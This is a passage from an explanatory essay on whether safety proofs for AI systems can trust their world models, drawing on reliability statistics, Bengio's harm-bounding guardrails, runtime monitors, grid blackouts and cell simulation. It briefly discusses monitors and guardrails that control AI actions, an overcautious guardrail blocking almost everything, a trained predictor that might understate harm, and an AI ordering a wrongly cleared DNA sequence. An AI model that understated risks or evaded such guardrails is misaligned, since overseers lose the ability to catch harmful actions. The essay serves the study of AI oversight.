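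Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures and fixes to 1,054 after 130. Reliability grew less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix may also introduce a new fault. Combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, supports stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini think these are still far too weak. Twenty years later, they described how each of these kinds of argument had run into limits as the requirements became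 stricter.

Proof can now rule out many software faults that testers would take centuries to find. But the table also applies to any assumption that people can check only by watching. Suppose a meter on the tank's drain shows an outflow of at least 4 litres a minute for 3,000 hours. The engineer can then be 95 percent confident that the chance of a violation is below 0.1 percent an hour. If that limit is correct, the formula for many steps gives the assumption at least a 97.6 percent chance of holding through the next 24 hours. If the 3,000 hours ran from April to August, they are little use as evidence about the leaves in October. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test conditions have to be statistically representative of actual use, and when they wrote, nobody knew how to carry a reliability figure over from one environment to another.

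### By how much is the model wrong?

Treating a model as simply right or wrong is crude, because most engineering models are slightly wrong everywhere. Statisticians often estimate the size of the error instead. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added a discrepancy term for this purpose. Leaving out a scaling factor, their equation is

measurement = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

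where η is the model's output for a setting x and an unknown parameter θ, and δ is the difference between reality and the best version of the model.

*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) shows what happens without this term. The paper uses a simple simulated machine that turns effort x into work. The model ignores friction, so it predicts work of θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency. The simulated machine loses more to friction as the effort rises, and its work is 0.65x/(1 + x/20). Fitting the model to measurements at efforts up to 4 gives an efficiency of about 0.56 instead of 0.65. Extra measurements make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true value. At an effort of 6, the fitted model predicts 3.4 units of work, while the machine delivers 3.0.

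When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added a flexible discrepancy term, predictions within the range of the data became accurate. They recovered the true efficiency only after they also supplied realistic information about the discrepancy, such as that it is zero when the effort is zero. Measurements alone can't distinguish a machine with low efficiency from an efficient one with friction. Outside the measured range, the data barely limit δ, and the engineer has to rely on knowledge of friction. This is a problem for safety proofs, which often concern conditions that nobody has measured because they are dangerous.

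### The most cautious plausible theory

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has worked on a way to use data to calculate a limit on harm while an AI system is running. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a committee. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence, and one unknown member is right. If the committee averages their estimates of harm, the majority can outvote the member who is right. If it uses the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the harm. But some members hold far-fetched theories, so the committee should consider only members whose theories are still plausible.

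They make "plausible" precise by ranking theories by their posterior probability, which is the probability each has after the evidence. A theory stays in if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Suppose an AI system wants to open the tank's valve fully for an hour, and it considers three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of overflow |
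|---|---|---|
| Drain clear | 90% | 0.1% |
| Drain partly blocked | 9% | 5% |
| Drain fully blocked | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of an overflow is about 1.4 percent. The cautious estimate is 5 percent when α is 0.05, which keeps the first two theories, and 90 percent when α is 0.005, which keeps all three. A guardrail that blocks any action with an estimate above 2 percent would let the valve open if it used the average, but not if it used either cautious estimate.

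Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate is never below the true chance of harm. (Here δ is a small probability, unrelated to the discrepancy term.) If the true theory generates the data, then 1 divided by its posterior probability never rises on average as data arrive. A positive quantity with this property has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior, and the theory stays in the plausible set. The result doesn't require the data to be independent samples from fixed conditions. A tighter version does, but its authors regard that assumption as unrealistic.

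The result has the same form as the basic bound, with δ in place of ε. If the guardrail allows only actions whose cautious estimate of harm is at most C, the chance that an allowed action causes harm is at most (1 − δ)C + δ. Making this bound tiny requires a tiny δ, which requires an even smaller α, and a smaller α admits increasingly far-fetched theories.

The paper's experiment shows how much reward this can sacrifice. A simulated agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and the game "exploded" if a reward went above a threshold, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely theories of the rewards. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed roughly like a guardrail that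 used the ordinary average. But with that many equally likely theories, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems.

The guarantee also assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered. If none of the theories includes leaves, even the most cautious one will not predict harm from them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future bounds might use partial explanations, like people's cautious accounts of what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly. These partial explanations resemble the partial hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism.

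### From the committee to a trained predictor

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* leaves open how to calculate posterior probabilities for realistic theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training an AI system to estimate them. This "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail by blocking another AI system's action when the estimated chance of harm exceeds a threshold.

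A trained network might depart from the true posterior, and might do so in a way that consistently understates harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put a limit on that risk:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The paper defines R by grouping randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Both arguments are about how training should work, and for one key stage, preparing the training data, the paper gives requirements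 but no finished algorithm. The guardrail in this version measures how much an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with giving no answer, which avoids the problem of a floor under every risk.

The theorem limits the gap between the network and the posterior, but ε concerns the gap between the posterior and the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues write that whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems", and they place honest mistakes from too little data outside the paper's scope. So an engineer who used such a predictor would still need an ε.

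Today's language models would need training of this kind to do the job. A coherent predictor's direct estimate of the probability of an overflow should equal the average of its estimates for a clear drain and a blocked drain, weighted by how likely each is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether frontier models meet this condition without special training. It cites earlier work in which language models broke even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one.

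### Handing over to a safe mode

Engineers can also reduce the harm from a wrong model by watching for signs that it is wrong, as Mitsch and Platzer do with their monitor. A model with probabilities is harder to monitor, because a single reading rarely contradicts it. If the model gives an event a 1 percent chance each hour, seeing it once proves little. Running an ordinary statistical test every hour doesn't work either, because a test with a 5 percent rate of false alarms will eventually raise one.

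Betting solves this problem too. Suppose that, under the model, the chance that the drain runs slow in any hour is at most 1 percent. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 10 after a slow hour and by 10/11 after a normal one. If the model is right, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however long the monitor runs. Two slow hours within the first 18 take the stake past 20, which triggers the safe mode. Tests whose false alarm limit holds however long they run are called anytime-valid, and *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) is about using them with models that contain sets of probabilities.

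Engineers can also learn the monitor's model from data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose learned monitor is guaranteed to converge to an ideal one. In their experiments, the learned monitors were more accurate and more cautious than the alternatives, especially than those that used no model.

An alarm is useful only if there is something safe to do next. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can just switch off the controller of a moving car. They propose a backup controller with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions about the road, so that it still works when the main model has failed. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that after detecting that visibility has dropped or a sensor has become unreliable, a car also has to work out what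 the change means for safe driving, which requires a model of causes as well as correlations.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. With ε at one in a million per one-second step, the guaranteed chance of safety over a one-hour approval period is 99.6 percent. Over 278 such periods, or about a million steps, the guarantee falls back to 37 percent unless the checks between periods catch errors in the model. A new proof from the same model would catch none, so each renewal has to include new observations.

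With a monitor in place, a wrong model causes harm only if the monitor misses the error or the safe mode fails to prevent the harm. Let m be the chance of that happening when the model is wrong. The bound then becomes

P(harm) ≤ (1 − ε)p + εm.

With p at one in a billion, ε at one in a thousand and m at one in a hundred, this is about one in 100,000, a hundred times better than without the monitor. But m also needs evidence. Engineers can estimate it for a blocked drain by deliberately blocking the drain and seeing whether the inlet closes in time. For a fault that nobody has thought of, they have to argue that the gauge would also show it early enough for the safe mode to help. In the tank example, there are about two hours between the leaf and the flood, but if an AI system orders a DNA sequence that its model wrongly classes as harmless, the first observation to contradict the model may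 be an infection.

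## Whether small model errors stay small: evidence from power grids

Every model of a physical system is slightly wrong, so the value of a safety proof depends on how much slight errors change the result. If their effects stay small, engineers can add a safety margin and rely on the proof. That would support people who think formalising the world only takes more work, and people who think it is enough to state how far the model can be trusted. Both positions are harder to defend if an equation with a slightly wrong form can make an unstable system appear stable.

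Power grids should be a favourable case for formal modelling. People built the grids, the physics has been known for more than a century, and instruments measure the main lines many times a second. After a grid fails, engineers can simulate the same events with their model and compare the result with the recordings.

### What a stability proof for a generator establishes

All the generators on an alternating-current grid have to turn in step. The swing equation relates a generator's speed to the balance between the power it gets from its turbine and the power it delivers. Let φ be the angle by which its rotor leads the rest of the grid, and ω the rate at which that angle changes. Then

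M × (rate of change of ω) = P − K sin φ − Dω.

P is the power from the turbine, K sin φ is the power the grid draws, M measures the rotor's inertia, and D measures damping, the effects that resist swinging. If the turbine supplies more power than the grid draws, the rotor speeds up and φ grows.

Suppose K = 2P. The two powers balance at 30 degrees, where sin φ is one half, and after a small push the rotor swings back towards that angle. They balance again at 150 degrees, but beyond that the grid draws less than the turbine supplies, so the rotor runs away and falls out of step. To prove that a disturbance won't carry it that far, define

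E = ½Mω² − Pφ − K cos φ.

By the swing equation, E changes at the rate −Dω², so it never rises if D is not negative. The proof about the weight on a spring used the same idea. Calculated with angles in radians, E is 1.37P higher for a rotor at rest at 150 degrees than for one at rest at 30 degrees. A jolt that gives a rotor at rest at 30 degrees less than 1.37P of kinetic energy therefore cannot throw it out of step. Engineers have similar proofs for networks of many generators, under simplifying assumptions such as that the lines lose no energy.

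The proof is fairly robust to wrong numbers. If K is really 10 percent lower, the limit on the jolt falls from 1.37P to 1.03P, and an engineer who allowed for that error would still be safe. But when D is near zero, a small error can change its sign and reverse the conclusion. Automatic controls and electrical loads can react to a swing in a way that amplifies it, which makes D negative. E then rises, each swing is larger than the last, and the smallest disturbance eventually throws the rotor out of step.

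### Growing swings on 10 August 1996

That reversal happened in western North America on a hot afternoon. A transmission line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and shorted, and the 1,300 megawatts it was carrying moved to other lines. Five minutes later, faulty protection equipment began disconnecting thirteen generators at the McNary power plant. Power started to swing between north and south about once every four seconds. After 75 seconds, the lines between Oregon and California tripped, the grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

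Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated the same sequence of events with the standard model, which the region's utilities had assembled from their own data. The simulated grid was stable. Its swings died away, its voltages held up, and its frequency dipped by only 60 percent of the recorded amount.

The standard model's damping was 8.1 percent, according to a discussion printed with the paper, so each simulated swing was about 40 percent smaller than the one before. The recordings showed damping of −2.66 percent once the swings had begun to grow, so each was about 18 percent larger than the one before.

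The team made five changes before simulation and recordings agreed:

- They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current link to Los Angeles with a detailed one. In the old version the link carried constant power, but the real link had joined in the swings.
- They added the automatic system that raises output elsewhere when generators drop out. Studies of this kind normally left it out. On the day, it sent more power down lines that were already strained.
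- They stopped large steam plants from responding at once to the fall in frequency, since real boilers can take minutes.
- They added the actual voltage controls of power plants on the lower Columbia River, several of which gave less support than the standard model assumed.
- They changed the model of customers' demand to include electric motors, because air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running that day.

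| Stage | Damping, recorded | Damping, repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0% | 0% |
| After output rose elsewhere | −2.66% | −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | −7.62% | −6.35% |

The match is close, but the team already knew what had happened. After the first four changes, the simulated grid still had too much damping, so they altered the loads to improve the comparison. In the printed discussion, three engineers from the consultancy Powertech wrote that they had reproduced the swings with a different, simpler change to the loads. They thought that retuning controls at three plants in southern California would have prevented the break-up, and that the break-up would have happened even with much healthier voltages. Kosterev and colleagues thought that equipment to support the voltage would have prevented it. They objected that the Powertech load model had no physical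 basis, and that a model that fits one condition well may fit others poorly. Both models reproduced the swings but led to different advice about preventing break-ups, a problem Oreskes and colleagues had warned about in groundwater modelling.

None of the five repairs involved new physics, and few were surprises. John Hauer, speaking for a regional working group on oscillations, wrote in the same discussion that the group had reported nearly all of these faults years earlier. The authors replied that the region had approved its modelling groups' recommendations but had not carried them out. Hauer's measurements also show that the grid's damping fell from 8.4 percent in the morning to 3.7 percent shortly before three o'clock, and was 3.5 percent when the first line failed. A monitor that tracked damping would have given almost an hour's warning that the margin was shrinking.

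The outage led to better models. Western power plants must now undergo performance tests, with updates every five years that feed into the shared model, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Loads are harder to model, because nobody can test millions of customers' appliances. Kosterev (2013) told other engineers that they could tune load models to reproduce past events, but that such models predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail".

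### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Nearly thirty years later, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within about 90 seconds. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout driven by excessive voltage.

Alternating current carries reactive power, which moves back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and hold the voltage down.

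In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two episodes of swings. Operators damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. At 12:32, voltages on the 400-kilovolt network were still below 420 kilovolts. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that large wind and solar plants then cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when they cut output they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose further.

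| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips because of high voltage, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
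| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, trips |

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. Spain allowed its network to reach 435 kilovolts, while neighbouring countries kept to 420. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so the margin was at most 5 kilovolts.

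A model based on this grid's rules would have been wrong in several ways. Some plants' protection tripped at a lower voltage than required, or tripped immediately when it should have waited. Several large conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than they were supposed to. Rooftop solar systems also switched off as the voltage rose, and the operators could not monitor or control most of them. pv magazine reports that local network operators had no production data for generators below 1 megawatt. The automatic defences worked as designed, but their designers had planned mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency.

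It is unclear how far the operators' own simulations misled them. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that the public reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. EPRI, an American research institute, conducted the review for Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with a stake in who is blamed. The review also found that high voltages had repeatedly disconnected plants and customers in earlier years. So it was already known that high voltage could disconnect plants, even if nobody had planned for a cascade of such disconnections.

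The known equations seem able to describe the event. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces it on a standard test network. The expert panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the M of the swing equation, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with France. The panel could not explain every disconnection, because some owners had no fault records.

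### Settings on file and settings in the field

Both blackouts could be exceptional. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has better evidence on how often grid models are wrong. It has studied plants that connect to the grid through inverters, the electronics that turn the output of solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines into alternating current. Software determines how an inverter reacts to a disturbance, so identical inverters with different settings can behave quite differently.

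NERC (2025) analysed ten disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (NERC, 2025) adds that planning studies had not predicted the major events, and that NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards.

NERC then asked owners for their equipment settings and checked 150 plants against the models. The table gives the share of plants whose reported field setting matched the one in the model of the whole interconnected grid.

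| Setting | Match |
|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% |
| How strongly it responds when frequency is high | 30% |
| Voltage at which it enters its high-voltage mode | 37% |
| Voltage at which it enters its low-voltage mode | 27% |

The documents matched one another much more closely than they matched the equipment. For the low-voltage setting, the values that owners typed in as their model data matched their model files 93 percent of the time. Those files matched the field settings only 38 percent of the time, so comparing the documents alone would not have revealed the mismatch with the equipment.

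These figures probably overstate the errors in the models. Many owners did not have the data readily available and relied on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form, so some of the reported field settings may be wrong. A mismatch can also be too small to matter. But the ten disturbances did happen, and an owner who cannot find a plant's settings has no way to confirm that its model is accurate.

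Most of these are parameter errors. Putting a range around a parameter works well when the effect of an error is proportional to its size. But a protection setting is a threshold, so a model that has the setting wrong by 1 percent may show a plant staying connected when the real plant drops its entire output. The settings can also change after someone has checked them. NERC warns owners to make sure that updating an inverter's built-in software doesn't reset its controls to factory values.

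Other errors are structural. Traditional models treat all the customers in an area as a simple mixture of loads. Australia's grid operator, AEMO, compared newer models, which represent motors and rooftop solar explicitly, with recordings of three disturbances. *Validation of Dynamic Models for Distributed PV and Composite Load* (AEMO, 2025) reports that these models reproduced the measurements much better than the traditional ones did, including customers' equipment and solar panels disconnecting when the voltage dips.

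### Fish in a pond

Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that structural error is dangerous in principle. Researchers already knew that a tiny error in the starting point can ruin a forecast of a chaotic system. The paper's argument is that a tiny error in the equation can ruin it too, even if the forecaster makes no mistake about the starting point.

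Their example is a population of fish. Let x be the population as a share of the largest possible one. The forecaster's model is the logistic map, in which the next value of x is 4x(1 − x). In the real pond, the next value is 4x(1 − x) multiplied by 0.98 + 0.08x(1 − x). For a single step, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.005. Starting both from exactly 0.3 gives these values:

| Step | Model | Pond |
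|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.905 |

By the tenth step, the model predicts that the fish have nearly died out, when the pond is actually a third full of fish. Using probabilities did not fix this: Frigg and colleagues started with a spread of possible populations and found that the model soon gave high probability to the wrong ones. Someone who used its forecasts to set betting odds could go bankrupt. The researchers concluded that forecasts from imperfect nonlinear models, including detailed projections of local climate, need a separate argument before anyone bases decisions on them.

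In *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016), Eric Winsberg and William Mark Goodwin replied that they accept the arithmetic but deny that one chosen example threatens modelling in general. Whether a structural error matters depends on the model, the quantity someone wants to predict and how far ahead. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), Lucas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg examined the mathematics behind the general claim. Theorists call a system structurally stable if every sufficiently similar equation produces the same overall pattern of behaviour. Many systems fail this condition, but a single similar equation that behaves differently is enough for failure, so it doesn't follow that most similar equations give bad forecasts, or that they do so quickly.

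The critics are right about this, and the pond example supports them. Both formulas always keep x between 0 and 1, so a proof that the fish never exceed the pond's capacity still holds despite the structural error that ruins the forecast. Safety proofs often concern limits like this.

There is also a simple test for when errors stay small. Let L be the model's Lipschitz bound, the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, and suppose that the model's prediction for a single step is wrong by at most η. After n steps, the error is at most

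η × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

If L is below 1, the bound is at most η/(1 − L), however long the system runs. If η is 0.005 and L is 0.5, for example, the error stays below 0.01. For the logistic map, L is 4, and by the fifth step the bound is about 1.7, which is too large to rule anything out. A proof assistant can check L, which is a property of the model, but η, like the discrepancy term, has to come from observation.

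In the tank example, a small model error can stay small or grow large. With the pipe fully open and an outflow that depends on depth, the level settled near 338 litres. If the pipe really delivers 1 percent more than the model assumes, the level settles about 7 litres higher. But suppose the tank starts empty and an installer has fitted a protective switch that shuts the drain at 340 litres. In the model, the water never reaches the switch, but the extra 1 percent raises the real level to 340 litres, the drain shuts, and the tank overflows less than four hours later.

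The Iberian grid resembled the tank with the switch because equipment that was holding the voltage down disconnected itself at a threshold. The 1996 failure came from a large η. The standard model had enough damping for a stability proof to succeed, with a margin of 8 percentage points, but its omissions and wrong controls hid effects that reduced damping by about 11 percentage points. Neither failure required the grid to be chaotic like the pond.

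### What would settle it for grids

Blackouts are a biased sample, because investigators examine models most closely after something has gone wrong. Grids stay up almost all the time, and operators plan them with these same models. This is some evidence that small model errors stay small, although cautious margins and automatic protection are part of the reason grids stay up.

A fairer test would check models against ordinary disturbances as well as disasters. Before each season, operators would freeze their model, state how far voltage, frequency and damping could depart from its predictions, and give an outside body a copy. After every lightning strike or generator failure, that body would check whether the measurements stayed within the stated range. By the rule for failure-free trials in the previous section, 300 representative disturbances without a miss would give 95 percent confidence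 that the model fails in fewer than 1 percent of such disturbances. If misses came mostly from wrong settings, better records and cheap labour could fix them. If they came from equipment or interactions that nobody had modelled, and kept coming after each repair, the stated limit on trust in the model would have to stay strict.

Operators could also disturb the grid on purpose. After 1996, the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Northwest's network, began a project to send small test signals through the direct-current link and measure the damping of the resulting oscillations. Such tests measure the margin directly, but small signals will not reveal a protection setting that trips equipment only at high voltage.

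Parts of this test are being developed. The Iberian panel recommended that operators save a common snapshot of the grid model immediately after every major event. In the United States, NERC has asked federal regulators to approve a revised standard for checking system models (Federal Register, 2026). But the record will have to be updated constantly because the grid keeps changing. According to modelling guidance from ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers, rough models of demand used to be good enough because individual loads were small and scattered, but very large loads are now connecting to the grid.

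## Whether a model can be complete when parts are unknown: evidence from cells

The engineers who repaired the model of the 1996 blackout already knew what motors and voltage controls do, so they only had to add them. Biologists can't always repair a model of a cell this way, because nobody knows what some of its parts do. A safety proof covers every combination of the parts in its model, but no other parts. If a cell contains a protein whose function is unknown, whoever writes the proof has to leave the protein out or assume something about it. Useful proofs could come long before biologists finish their work if it is enough to put a limit on what the unknown parts can do, but not if the proofs need a model of every part.

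### The smallest cell and its unexplained genes

The best candidate for a complete model is JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose synthetic genome contains little more than it needs to grow and divide in a rich laboratory medium. It has 493 genes, 452 of which code for proteins. Other cells are much harder to model completely. Even in *E. coli*, one of the most studied bacteria, about 1,600 genes, roughly a third of the total, lack experimental evidence of what they do, according to *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* (2026).

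According to the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), which built the bacterium, 149 genes in the first version, syn3.0, had no known function in 2016, and 92 of syn3A's genes still had none when researchers simulated it in 2022. The latest count is for syn3.0 and leaves around 40 of its 438 proteins without a proposed function. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, began with 56 proteins whose function nobody had managed to predict. They proposed functions for about a quarter of these by comparing their sequences and predicted shapes with those of better-known proteins. Some of the proposals are vague. For example, one protein probably carries a sugar into the cell, or perhaps the building blocks of DNA. Nearly all of the genes matter, because the designers kept only those whose loss would kill the bacterium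 or slow its growth.

These genes are known omissions in the terms of the NRC's guidance on reactors, although Danchin and Fang (2016) titled their paper about them *Unknown unknowns*. The genome sequence lists every gene, so a modeller knows that the proteins exist and can often count them. The modeller of the tank, by contrast, did not know that leaves were missing.

### Simulating one life cycle

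In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated syn3A from birth to division, including its metabolism, growth, changes in shape, and the copying and reading of its genes. They combined several methods because no single one suits the whole cell.

The simulation models metabolism with reaction equations, which give the rate at which the amount of each chemical changes. These equations work well for chemicals with many molecules but can mislead when there are only a few. When the cell divides, each molecule ends up in one daughter or the other almost as if by a coin toss. If a protein has eight copies, one daughter gets none in about one division in 128, whereas an equation for the average would give each daughter four. The simulation therefore treats such molecules as being made, meeting and breaking down at random.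 It also tracks their positions on a grid with 10-nanometre spacing. A separate program moves the chromosome, a chain of about 54,000 beads that each stand for ten letters of DNA. The programs exchange results as they run. For example, the metabolic equations determine the supply of DNA building blocks, which affects how fast the chromosome can be copied.

ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* (2026) reports that simulating one 105-minute life cycle takes four to six days on two graphics processors, and that the team ran 50 of these simulations. A critic of guaranteed safe AI cited a 2022 simulation against proofs that DNA is safe, but that simulation covered only 20 minutes.

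The simulated cells' average doubling time was within about two minutes of the measured 105 minutes. In the simulation, DNA near the point where copying starts was 1.28 times as common as DNA near where it ends, compared with about 1.2 times in real cells. The simulation also reproduced the lifetimes of RNA molecules, the distribution of proteins and the number of ribosomes, which make proteins.

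Some of these matches are not independent tests, because images of real cells constrained how the simulated cell grew and divided, and the team used DNA sequencing both to refine the model and to check it. The team also took the speed of DNA copying from measurements on related bacteria. Still, it is impressive that one model fits so many measurements when nobody could write reactions for dozens of the cell's proteins. This suggests that modellers can predict the average growth of an undisturbed cell without knowing every part.

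Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder than matching undisturbed cells. If an experimenter deletes an essential gene of unknown function, the real bacterium dies, but deleting that gene from the simulation should make almost no difference, because its protein has no simulated reactions. Safety proofs are mostly about interventions, so a good match with undisturbed cells is weak support for such a proof.

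### An invented force on the chromosomes

A more visible gap in the simulation was that the two copies of the chromosome did not separate after replication, so the team pushed them apart with an invented force of about 12 piconewtons. Syn3A lacks the systems that many other bacteria use to separate their chromosomes, and it was unclear whether the model was missing a mechanism.

Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, found that a wrong number could explain the problem. SMC complexes are protein machines that bind to DNA and reel it into loops, which helps to pull the two copies apart. Let N be the number of active complexes per chromosome, v the speed at which they reel in DNA, τ the time they stay attached and L the length of the chromosome. The share of the chromosome in loops is then roughly

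N × v × τ / L.

The chromosomes usually separated without help when the complexes together reeled in more than one chromosome's length of DNA in the time each stayed attached. In the earlier simulation, 50 complexes each reeled in 500 DNA letters a second but stayed attached for only 4 seconds, the interval at which the programs exchanged results. Together they reeled in 100,000 letters in that time, or 0.18 of the 543,379-letter chromosome. Experiments on other bacteria suggest that the complexes stay attached for a minute or more.

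The number of active SMC complexes in syn3A is still uncertain. Two surveys of the cell's proteins found about 202 and 48 copies of the main SMC protein, from which Maytin and colleagues estimate between 12 and 50 active complexes. If each works at 500 letters a second and stays attached for 65 seconds, as a similar complex does in *E. coli*, the figure is about 0.7 at the low end and 3.0 at the high end. The simulated chromosomes would probably fail to separate at the low end and succeed at the high end. An interval model would leave both outcomes possible, and a better protein count might rule one out.

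Other discrepancies look more like structural errors. Experimenters can map which stretches of DNA touch each other. The simulation reproduced this map only when the average loop was about as long as the whole chromosome, and the simulated complexes that gave the best match stayed attached for 2,500 seconds. Maytin and colleagues call such values unrealistic and suggest that real complexes sometimes grab a stretch of DNA that is far away along the chromosome but close in space, which the model doesn't allow.

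The simulated DNA also bunched up, although images of real cells show DNA spread throughout the cell. The team corrected this by repeatedly tripling the thickness of the DNA and then restoring it. The program could follow the DNA's natural movement for only microseconds out of every two seconds, so more computing might make the correction unnecessary. But the model may also lack a physical effect, perhaps the electrical repulsion between strands, in which case the DNA would still bunch up in a longer run.

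### Learned models and simple sums

Models that learn from experiments on whole cells avoid one of these difficulties, because nobody has to list the cell's parts. The cells used in the experiments already contain them, including those that nobody understands. Researchers change the activity of one or more genes, measure the activity of all the others, and train a model to predict the response to changes that were not in its training data.

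So far, such models have had trouble outperforming very simple rules. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them "foundation models" that had already been trained on large collections of cells. One test used an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models were given the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the results for the other 62.

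The simple rule was to add the single effects. If raising gene A increases a third gene's activity by 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, and raising gene B increases it by 0.2, the rule predicts an increase of 0.5 for the pair. All seven models had larger errors than this rule. The rule assumes that genes never interact, so a model that cannot beat it has not shown that it learned anything useful about interactions. A proof most needs a model to predict these interactions, since people can measure single effects directly. The models also failed to beat simple rules at predicting the effects of single genes absent from their training data. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline did better than the best deep-learning models, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

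Critics object to the metrics such studies use. Most genes barely respond to most changes, so a method that always predicts something close to the average response has a low average error even though it misses the few responses biologists care about. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that calls the metrics miscalibrated. *Systema* (2025) found that, on ten datasets, the average over all altered cells, or over the cells that shared one of the altered genes, performed about as well as three established models. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), notes that foundation models do better on some other metrics and concludes that "the jury is still out".

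The critics are right that a model can have a low average error and still be useless. But their point doesn't help with a safety proof, which needs a limit on how wrong an individual prediction can be. A good average on any of these metrics can hide a large error on the gene that matters.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute in California runs an annual competition in which teams predict experimental results that the organisers keep hidden. In 2025, more than 1,200 teams predicted how one line of human stem cells would respond when experimenters reduced the activity of individual genes. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not yet consistently beat simple baselines.

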